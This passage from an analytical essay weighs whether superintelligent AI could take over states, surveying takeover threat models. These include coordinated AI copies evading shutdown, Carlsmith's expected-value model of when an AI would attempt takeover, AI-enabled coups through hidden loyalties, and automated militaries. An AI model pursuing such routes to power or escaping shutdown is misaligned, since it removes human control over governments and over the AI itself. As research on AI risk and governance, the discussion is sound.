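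Karnofsky took his figures from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system arrives around 2036. He found that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would be equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They would outnumber Google's staff by more than 1,000 to one and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. They could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them.

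The estimate depends heavily on how much compute it takes to train the system relative to running it. A system that reasons at length before each answer takes more compute to run, so the same hardware supports fewer copies. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be several million copies, more than the number of active troops in any army.

An organisation needs many workers who share a purpose. Intelligence alone doesn't provide them, but a population of AI copies might be an organisation from the start. Karnofsky openly assumes the shared purpose. He asks what would happen if AI systems, including most of those that people were using to defend themselves, coordinated to overthrow humanity. He therefore doubts that having many rival companies and governments with AI would protect anyone, since only the systems' total numbers and resources matter if they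 are on the same side. That is a lot to assume, because although copies of one model have the same training and may well agree more than people do, it is less clear why a rival company's model would join them.

People could also turn off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects such a large population of AIs to find some way to become safe from shutdown. He thinks that by default people will already be using AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and may have given them control of many robots and weapons. An AI in that position would have gotten much of its power from the people who gave it access.

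Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill everyone, enslave them or confine them by force. Only enslavement and confinement would leave anyone to govern, and both would require guards, who might have to be machines.

### Authority, trust and the automated firm

Patel used his joke about Stalin to challenge a definition of intelligence, but he also argues in the essay that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. AI companies mostly train their models on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and getting better at coding doesn't give a model authority or trust.

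According to Patel, intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with a nation's success. The national IQ figures are weak evidence, because many come from small or unrepresentative samples and because prosperity itself raises test scores through better schooling and health.

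Patel remarks that physicists are not running the world, but this doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant. Somebody with an IQ of 70 would be very unlikely to become president, even if ten extra points would make little difference to someone who already is. Among people with a realistic chance of high office, ambition, luck and charm may decide who wins, because nearly all of them are intelligent enough. Much political talent is also cognitive, such as the ability to sense that an ally is about to defect. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and claims only that present training isn't strongly correlated with power.

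Comparisons between people may also be a poor guide to a mind far beyond all of them, since the gap might be more like the one between humans and lions. This reply depends on people being close in ability, which Grace doubts. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, while estimates of the gap between amateurs and a player who moves at random run from 400 to 2,800. The human range is therefore wide, at least in chess, and large differences in ability among people have not produced matching differences in power. Comparisons between species are also inconclusive, since elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them.

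If power comes from trust, an AI could try to earn it in a way no human candidate can, by talking separately with every voter in the country at once, remembering each one, and never tiring. But this advantage comes more from running many copies than from intelligence, and a rival candidate could use the same technology. Voters would also need a reason to believe the system was sincere, which friendly conversations might not provide, however many it held.

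Patel thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways than a single AI is to outthink everyone. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the two are hard to separate. The reader argued that humans need leaders to bring together different people's knowledge, plans and physical strength. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies with the same goals wouldn't need such leaders, so a firm made of them could both outthink and outcompete its rivals.

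Corporations pursue goals, seek power, and can do far more than any individual, yet they haven't taken over the world. Grace argues that the usual case for AI risk would apply to them too, unless it relies on some difference between a corporation and an AI. One possible difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along with a crime or report it. An automated firm would lack that safeguard, but it would still have owners, who would normally receive its profits. Even a firm that supplied everyone would be like Weber's monopolist bank, able to dictate terms but not to give orders to the police.

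### Institutions that set the pace

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent because it blurs this distinction. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control. Like Grace, they think human power comes more from tools and accumulated knowledge than from brains. They argue that people can therefore let a system become very capable without letting it become powerful, for example by giving it only the permissions its job requires and monitoring how it uses them.

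In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Each step takes time. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan compares this with electricity, which required factories to change their organisation as well as their motors.

In the same slides, Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where humans lose because they can't compute fast enough. In medical research, missing knowledge holds them back, and in writing there may be limits that no amount of ability removes. This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison because political tasks also vary in how much they resemble chess. Working out which legislators might change their votes is somewhat like chess, but predicting whether a regiment will fire on a crowd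 is different, because the soldiers themselves may not know beforehand.

Kapoor and Narayanan now take faster progress more seriously than they did in 2025, when they rejected scenarios in which AI capabilities suddenly take off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research on AI. Their early tests suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the original framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

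Kapoor and colleagues accuse both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics of ignoring these bottlenecks. Their example is a superintelligence that discovers drugs rapidly but still has to wait years for clinical trials. The example works less well for a takeover, because an AI trying to seize power wouldn't wait for approval. Slow institutions might even help it, if officials took months to agree on a response. But an AI can misuse only the systems it can reach, and slow adoption limits their number. The bottlenecks are therefore better evidence about when an AI could become dangerous than about what would stop it afterwards.

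The political scientist Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, gives an example closer to government. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, water workers fear losing their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs sell water at extortionate prices and will use violence to protect their business. In Fukuyama's view, a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

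That seems too strong, since cities do sometimes build water systems despite such opposition. Somebody works out a deal, perhaps with guaranteed jobs for the workers and charges that rise slowly, and a superintelligence might find one that no human had thought of. But the workers would accept it only if they believed the guarantee would be kept, and only someone with authority over the budget can ensure that. The police would have to deal with the gangs. The AI could therefore design a much better offer and still need a mayor to make it.

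In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a similar view of officials. They argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy that could really do without humans.

### How easy a takeover would have to be

The dispute so far has been about whether an AI could take over. Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI would find it worth trying, and finds that the classic argument depends heavily on takeover being easy. He sorts the conditions for an attempt into three groups. The AI must be able to make plans and act on them. It must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. And its incentives must favour the attempt over the alternatives.

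The incentives depend on how good the AI's best peaceful option is, how much more it would get by taking over, how strongly it objects to the necessary means, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Suppose it values success at S, failure at F and its best peaceful option at B, with a probability p of success. If it reasons roughly in terms of expected value, it will try when

pS + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F)/(S − F).

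If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and peaceful work at 90, it will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%. An AI that expected to get only 5 from peaceful work, perhaps because its developers were about to replace it, would try with a 6% chance. If success is practically certain, even an AI that is nearly satisfied with its situation will try, because the attempt carries almost no risk.

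The number of routes to takeover matters too. Suppose developers have trained an AI to object strongly to lying. If it has a hundred ways to take over, one of them probably avoids anything it counts as a lie. If it has only two, and both involve deceiving people, the training might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith thinks the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly assume an AI with a very high chance of success by a very wide variety of methods. He agrees that the situation would be extremely frightening if that were true, but if it is even somewhat false, the details of the AI's motivations matter a great deal.

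If an AI weighs its chance of success against its peaceful alternatives, the obstacles in political theory matter more, because they can prevent a takeover without making it impossible. A general who might refuse, or a ministry that might stop work, lowers the chance of success, and an AI with a good peaceful alternative may then decide against trying. Such obstacles are much less likely to deter an AI that overestimates its chances. Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances reasonably well.

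### Taxing people instead of robbing them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how an AI would treat people as they grow weaker, assuming it wants resources and cares nothing for them. At first, people can still punish the AI. It wants zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. It will buy the zinc if being punished for theft would leave it worse off than paying, and if people would find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment.

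Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can then take some of their production to a rival that steals less, so each AI has a reason to limit what it takes. If there are no rivals, or people can't leave, the AI still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything stop producing much. A strong enough ruler has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in its subjects' output.

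Suppose the AI could steal zinc worth 10 this year and then only 2 a year, because people would have little reason to mine more. Or it could tax them and collect 6 every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Taxing is at least as good when

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. An AI that values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's will tax. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. It might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

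In the bleakest of Thompson's cases, an AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, since an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance, which it would do if it valued the later delivery enough to prefer the deal to ignoring people. This resembles Sharp's idea of withholding cooperation, except that here people withhold their work from an AI that could take anything they had already made. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

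These results depend on what the AI could get without people. In the example, it collects only 2 a year after robbing them. If it could use their land and machines to produce 5 a year itself, δ would have to be at least 0.8 for it to prefer taxation. At 6 or more, no amount of patience would make it prefer taxation. Thompson replies that an AI better than people at everything would still gain by leaving zinc to them and using its own computing power for harder problems. That shows it could gain from their work, but not that their work would be worth more to it than the land and electricity they use. Carthorses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their owners stopped keeping them once the feed cost more than the work was worth.

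Some researchers want to make AI systems safer by giving them only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power. In light of this model, Thompson warns that a short-sighted AI that already had great power would be more likely to plunder. Short-term goals may make a takeover less likely but its consequences worse.

A patient AI in this model would be a kind of government, since it would tax people and leave them alive to pay. But Thompson assumes the AI has overwhelming strength from the start, so the model can't show that intelligence would produce that strength.

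### The facts in dispute

People in this debate disagree about how readily an AI could use intelligence to gain everything else that political power requires, and the answer depends on several factual claims. Hardly anyone thinks that a mind cut off from the world could govern it, or that intelligence is useless to a ruler.

One disagreement is over how far skill can change people's minds. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be far better than any human at getting people to do what it wants. Patel and Fukuyama think that whether people cooperate depends more on their interests and on whether the person asking has authority. If a colonel would refuse any stranger, however well the stranger argued, an AI may gain little by being more persuasive.

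Karnofsky's several hundred million copies can help AI take over a government only if they work for each other. If they work faithfully for the companies and governments that run them, they will give those companies and governments more power.

The two sides also disagree about speed. Bostrom thought an AI might improve itself and turn its skills into money and weapons before anyone could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to become power only as fast as organisations adopt them, although they would reconsider if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Grace also questions whether an advantage in intelligence grows faster than an advantage in money, allies and political office. People who already have those can use them to get more, and can buy AI of their own.

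Another question is how much access people will give AI systems. Karnofsky expects people to connect them to most of the economy, and perhaps to weapons, before discovering that anything is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can limit what a system may do as it becomes more capable. Whether that happens depends partly on engineering, but also on whether companies and armies will accept the disadvantages of these limits while their competitors do without them.

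Finally, they disagree about how long an AI would need human labour. As long as it does, people can bargain with it or refuse to work, and Thompson's AI has a reason to leave them enough to live on. Once machines can do that work more cheaply, the AI would no longer have much need for willing followers.

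## Whether machines could replace human followers and soldiers

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that robot soldiers could end rulers' dependence on other people. In *On Violence* (1970), she argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Robot soldiers, she wrote, would "eliminate the human factor completely", so one man could destroy anybody he liked by pushing a button.

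Arendt used "power" to mean something people have when they act together and lose when their group breaks up. She distinguished it from violence, which depends on tools. A man with a gun gets instant obedience, but in her view he can never get power that way. A ruler with nothing but a robot army could therefore use a great deal of violence but would have no power in Arendt's sense. In the terms used here, the ruler would have command without legitimacy.

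Arendt's exception for robot soldiers covers less than it seems to, because a ruler who kills people at the push of a button cannot tax them. Robots could replace the praetorian guards, whom Hume said an emperor had to lead by their opinion, but somebody would still have to run the grain supply. In 1970 no machine could do much of a clerk's work. Some now can, so people who worry about Arendt's exception today imagine machines replacing civil servants as well as soldiers. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition, whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, could then shrink to a handful of people, or to nobody besides the ruler.

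The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes an extreme case of this, in which a military research agency builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the project decides to seize power. In this scenario, the president could send the army to capture the data centres, but the army would lose. The essay's claim that the army would lose relies on Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict that a superintelligence would win but don't explain how.

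A commenter replied that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable governments there. The commenter also said that people inside an organisation often defect or sabotage its plans when its leaders try to grab power, and that data centres would still need the host country's energy and workers. These objections are good ones if a small group has a brilliant AI and a human staff, but they are weaker if machines do everything. Americans tired of those wars partly because American soldiers were dying in them, and robots could occupy a country without risking soldiers' lives or keeping them from their families.

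### Coups that need fewer accomplices

Anyone planning a coup normally has to recruit other people, who may refuse or inform the authorities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. They compare such coups to AI takeover because in both, superhuman AI seizes power, either for the people who control it or for itself. They consider coups about as important as takeover and much more neglected.

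"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors, one of which is AI that is loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and officials usually serve an institution, and some will balk at an illegal order. Replacing them with AI systems personally loyal to the head of state would remove that check.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. Someone inside an AI company could train a system that serves its users normally but obeys one person at critical moments. If ministries and armed forces then adopted the system, that person would gain power over all of them. AI systems that build their own successors might also train the same loyalty into them.

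The remaining risk factor Davidson and colleagues identify is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have AI far more capable than anyone else's, and could use it for strategy, hacking or weapons research before others caught up.

These dangers require very different amounts of intelligence. Machines that replaced a palace guard could be dangerous even if they were less intelligent than the human guards. Exclusive access to an AI is dangerous only if that AI is much more capable than what everyone else has, so this case comes closest to testing whether superior intelligence is enough. A system with a hidden loyalty gets its power from the agencies that trust it enough to install it.

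A coup also differs from an AI takeover in how the machines are acquired. A president can order a machine army through the defence budget and with legal authority, while a misaligned AI has no budget or permission. Once the machines are in place, though, they could serve an AI with its own goals as easily as they serve the president, because no human soldiers would be left to disobey. A leader who automates the guards to make a coup easier would therefore make an AI takeover easier too.

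### An army with nobody to refuse

As an order passes down an army, someone at each level has to break it into smaller ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes an instruction to steer a ship to certain coordinates and another to prepare the landing craft. The people who do this can also question an order, delay it or, if it is plainly unlawful, refuse it. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls this independence a safety valve. Armies allow very little of it, since they couldn't function if every lieutenant reconsidered every order, but it stops the whole army from automatically carrying out a mistake or a crime ordered from the top.

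The best-known example comes from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer indicated an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly thought the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop".

Automation is removing this independence, starting with the lowest ranks. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" design, one crewed aircraft directs several drones in place of human wingmen. A lead drone may soon take a general objective for a whole sector and divide the work among a swarm, which would move the human up another level. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this from continuing until one person commands a fully automated force. A hacker, an insider staging a coup or a misaligned AI that gained control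 of that position would then control the whole force.

The danger grows long before machines replace a whole army, because each officer they replace is one fewer person who might refuse an illegal order. If such an order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 do is about 1%. With two officers left it is 64%, and with one it is 80%. But real officers watch each other, and many will obey once they expect the others to, so a human chain of command protects a country less well than the 1% suggests.

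Nuclear states already have experience of overwhelming force under the control of very few people. American doctrine, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains, places authority over nuclear operations with the president. Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which armies can ensure with cryptographic authentication and well-protected communications.
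- Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised system can reach, and avoids a weakness that all the systems share.
- Soundness of command checks the order itself. It may require a second party to agree, or systems lower down to refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality.

Authentication can prove that an order came from the president, but not that the president should have given it. Only soundness of command restrains a leader who is staging a coup. Torges expects leaders to resist it because they would usually have to agree to limit themselves. They have good reasons to want the other safeguards, which protect their control. A self-interested ruler might therefore build an army that is well defended against hackers and misaligned AI but not against abuse by the ruler.

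Containment is also difficult because ten thousand drones running copies of one model would share any faults from its training, even if the drones couldn't communicate with each other. Buying models from several developers would help, unless those models had the same faults or cooperated with each other. The largest assumption in Karnofsky's argument is also that rival systems would cooperate against people.

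For now, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that a gap has opened between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can step in. Keating doubts that human approval removes the dangers of AI-enabled weapons even when there is time for it. An officer may be free to refuse but have no reason to if the AI is their only source of information about the target.

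### When the army's AI comes from one company

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model Karnofsky used, argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. They may need it to repair software flaws as quickly as other AI systems find them, to detect automated fraud, or to filter propaganda. Eventually every country's military might depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even without sharing a goal.

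Cotra thinks this dependence would be dangerous even if no system were misaligned. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other, but that could change if AI began to speed up AI research enormously. If ability doubled every year, a company with a three-month lead would have a system about 19% more capable than its rival's. If ability doubled every month, its system would be eight times as capable. No other company's system might then be good enough to defend against the leader's, and the police and the army would have to rely on one supplier. If that supplier had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government's AI staff would in effect be double agents. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the army.

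Keeping several companies level would reduce this risk, but a closer race leaves less time for safety work, and Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret retraining. Someone outside the company would need to check both requirements.

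The sales rule addresses what Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access, and the training rule addresses personal and hidden loyalties. Neither rule would end an army's dependence on one company if only that company sells an adequate model.

In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracting after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude models had been the first on the Pentagon's classified networks. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Media reports suggested that it was using OpenAI's models more widely but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

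So an army can come to depend on a model within a few years, even when competitors sell similar ones. But the Pentagon won the immediate fight, and Toh and Mullins say its new deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Anthropic could make itself hard to replace, but that is much less power than being able to give the army orders. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) thinks AI company leaders are less likely to take control than heads of government, mainly because the state would notice a company's growing power and could intervene. Cotra's scenario therefore works only if AI abilities improve so fast that the government can no longer intervene by the time it decides to.

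The dispute also showed that even an army without soldiers would depend on suppliers, who can refuse to provide what it wants. They have real influence only while the army has no alternative supplier, which is also when Cotra would worry about them most.

### Losing control without a seizure

In August 2026 Khursheed and TurnTrout argued that armies might hand military capability over to AI systems. A misaligned AI would then have an arsenal without having to capture one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes how people could permanently lose control of their states without any human or machine trying to seize power.

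"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and they can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed its population. If machines take over the work, that need disappears, and voting may not be enough to keep governments and economies serving people.

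Kulveit and colleagues think security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the population it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let the state stop a protest before it became large enough to matter.

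A government funded by the profits of AI companies rather than by taxes on its citizens has less reason to educate them or keep them content, just as an oil-funded government does. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted most laws, people might need an AI to find out what their rights were.

This could happen without a plot. States would automate because their rivals were doing so and because machines cost less and don't take bribes or build factions of their own. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. Elections continue and public services may even improve, but politicians rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them, and the boards that oversee AI decisions need other AI systems to understand those decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect their basic freedoms or, in the worst case, afford food and energy.

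Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to fix a problem in the economy can create a new one. If people lost their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens who once paid for the state would then live on its payments, so it would have economic leverage over them just as it stopped needing their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of incentives is convincing, but it describes what would follow if machines became better and cheaper than people in almost every role, and it offers little evidence about when that will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Citizens could also lose influence without AI gaining it, since a state that ignores them may still do whatever its president or its largest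 companies want. AI systems would be ruling only if the people at the top had stopped directing them too. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possible, but it would take more than the state no longer needing citizens as taxpayers and soldiers.

Superior intelligence matters little in this scenario, since the systems only have to be good enough and cheap enough for government offices to adopt them. This supports the view that power comes more from position than from ability, but it also suggests that the need for position would not keep AI out of government.

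The handover of military work to machines looks faster when measured by how many people use AI than by how much their work has changed. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the US military's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, had reached 1.5 million users by August 2026. But in September, Canter (2026) wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* that there was no sign at the Pentagon of a revolution in white-collar work. Both reports can be right, because an officer can draft a memo with a chatbot every morning and still make the same decisions, with the same colleagues, as before.

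Greater reliability may change this. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Skorburg argues that today's AI agents are too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but that the gap will close, mostly because people will rebuild their work around what AI does well. Waymo similarly started its driverless taxis in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out in a grid and the weather was predictably sunny, and used what it learned there to improve them. An office could likewise make AI reliable by simplifying its procedures, but its staff might then forget how to do the work without AI.

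### What an AI would have to capture

Jake Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, thinks these scenarios badly underestimate the physical side of an army. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he says a military takeover would require an AI that wanted to take over, could defeat or deter armed forces, and had carelessly been given the chance. He sees three broad ways it could gain hard power, which are to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten military and political leaders into not fighting back. It might also combine them.

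Most of the scenarios Steckler criticises involve existing weapons. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, with thousands of aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is behind locked doors, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. Steckler commanded one company among hundreds and was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

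Drones don't yet do much to reduce the need for human soldiers. Pilots still largely operate even the "AI-enabled" ones. The AI in these drones is narrow, unlike the general models that AI companies sell. Somebody has to switch on a small drone by hand, and crews launch some of the larger ones from catapults.

Steckler also expects replacement to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019.

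These facts are strong evidence that an AI couldn't seize today's American forces by hacking. They are weaker evidence about the forces of 2040. They also come from the country that spends the most on its military, and a small state with a few thousand troops and imported drones might be much easier to overpower. Size also gives less protection against an AI that works through the leaders, since two million troops take their orders from a few people at the top. The country's safety would then depend on whether officers would obey a suspicious order to stand down, which is more a matter of discipline and legitimacy than of hardware.

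Much of Steckler's evidence on slow change comes from his August study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). The study adds detail to his argument but isn't independent support for it, because he wrote both. It draws on his service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, the defence industry and universities. It sorts the barriers into technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, integration difficulties and oversight constraints.

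Replacing soldiers with machines faces specific technical barriers. A small drone can't carry much computing power, and the best object-detection models that run on such devices perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Jamming gives armies a reason to want drones that fly without a pilot's signal, but many units in Ukraine instead connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. Even Waymo still uses remote human operators when its cars meet a difficult situation, and city streets are more predictable than a battlefield.

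The study's best example of bureaucratic delay is the Army's new fitness test, which involved no advanced technology. The Army began developing the test in 2013, tried it out in 2017, made it official in 2022, ran into more trouble and adopted a revised version in June 2025. Steckler argues that if replacing a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how an army fights will take longer.

However, software faces fewer of these barriers, as Steckler acknowledges, and AI had already greatly sped up American targeting in the Iran war. Command may therefore be automated before combat. Human soldiers would then carry out orders that AI systems had largely prepared. They could still refuse, but they might not know whether a person or an AI had made the judgments behind an order.

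### Whether the obstacles fall together

Steckler mainly argues that a takeover is improbable because it requires so many unlikely things to happen, though he concedes that a superintelligence could overcome any single obstacle. For example, if an AI had to overcome five independent obstacles and had an even chance with each, its chance of overcoming all five would be about 3%.

The answer changes a great deal if something could remove all five at once. Let c be the chance of such an event. To keep each obstacle's overall chance at one half, the chance of overcoming it without that event must be

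q = (0.5 − c)/(1 − c),

and the chance of overcoming all five is c + (1 − c)q⁵.

| Chance of an event that removes all five | Chance of overcoming all five |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |

Each obstacle looks just as hard in every row. Once c is more than a few per cent, the total is barely higher than c, so someone estimating the risk should spend less time on the individual obstacles and more on what could remove them all at once.

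Steckler's Carnegie study finds that a total war with an equal adversary such as China would reduce most of the eight barriers to building a heavily automated military, though not all. Political will would speed up research and reviews and win over reluctant officers. Some technical and industrial problems would remain, as would the difficulty of making everything work together. Suppose each barrier independently has a 50% chance of being overcome in peacetime, so the chance of overcoming all eight is 0.4%. If war removed five and left the other three unchanged, the chance would be 12.5%, about thirty times higher. To take over, an AI would also have to try to turn that military against the government, and succeed.

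Policy can also remove several barriers at once. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in 18 months the Pentagon removed internal barriers to adopting AI that no statute required. They add that adoption will stay confined to a few offices unless the department also builds up its workforce and infrastructure.

Superintelligence might be the common cause. An AI clever enough to solve the technical problems might also design cheaper factories and write persuasive answers to sceptical generals. Its intelligence would help less with obstacles that mainly require physical work or other people's trust, at least while people were still doing the work. The dispute about c is therefore part of the earlier dispute about how readily intelligence turns into other kinds of power.

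An AI with several routes to power needs only one of them to work. If it has three independent routes and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If each route instead had its own five independent obstacles, and the AI had a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle, each route would work about 3% of the time and at least one of the three would work about 9% of the time.

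An AI's routes to power are rarely independent either, since all of them fail if it doesn't want power. Suppose there are three routes, only one AI in five would try them, and each route would work half the time for an AI that tried. Each route then has a 10% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 17.5%, compared with 27% if the routes were independent. A shared cause makes an AI more likely to get past every obstacle on one route, but it also makes a second route less likely to succeed where the first failed.

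Which calculation applies depends on whether the AI needs all of the listed things or only one, and on whether a single event would change several of them. Steckler's three ways of gaining hard power are alternatives, so their probabilities partly add up, but the probabilities of the steps within each way have to be multiplied. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the number of routes, while Steckler emphasizes the number of steps in each. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the 50% and 10% figures only illustrate how much the structure matters.

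The structure is partly a matter of choice. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight rather than abolish them, mostly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. This would also help preserve some obstacles when a war removed the others, provided there were people to do the work. In 2022, the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing its responsible use of AI. By February 2026, that office had filled three of its ten positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

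## What coups and conquests show

No AI has tried to seize a state, but people have tried hundreds of times since the Second World War. We can use political scientists' records of these attempts to learn what the winners had that the losers lacked, and whether better thinking could have supplied it, but not to estimate an AI's chance of success.

### How often coups succeed, and for whom

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) set out to list every coup attempt in the world since 1950, and they still update the list. They include illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive, and count an attempt as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The list had 491 attempts up to 2024, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the successes at 245, almost exactly half.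 Success rates vary widely by country. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela.

These totals will soon change. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset from the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%.

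A 50% success rate is high for something so dangerous, but an outsider can't infer much from it about their own chances. The definition of a coup covers only attempts by people who already have a place in the state, and they mostly act when they think they will win. An officer who sounds out a few colleagues, finds little support and drops the idea isn't counted.

Rank matters even among insiders. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that soldiers led most coup attempts from 1950 to 2020, and civilians led only a few. High-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders. Coups led by generals also succeed much more often than coups led by majors or sergeants, surely in part because generals have more troops. Generals may also be abler on average, since armies promote people partly on ability, but the difference is probably too small to explain the gap in success.

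### Joining the side that others will join

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers another explanation for the advantage of rank in *Seizing Power* (2014). He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

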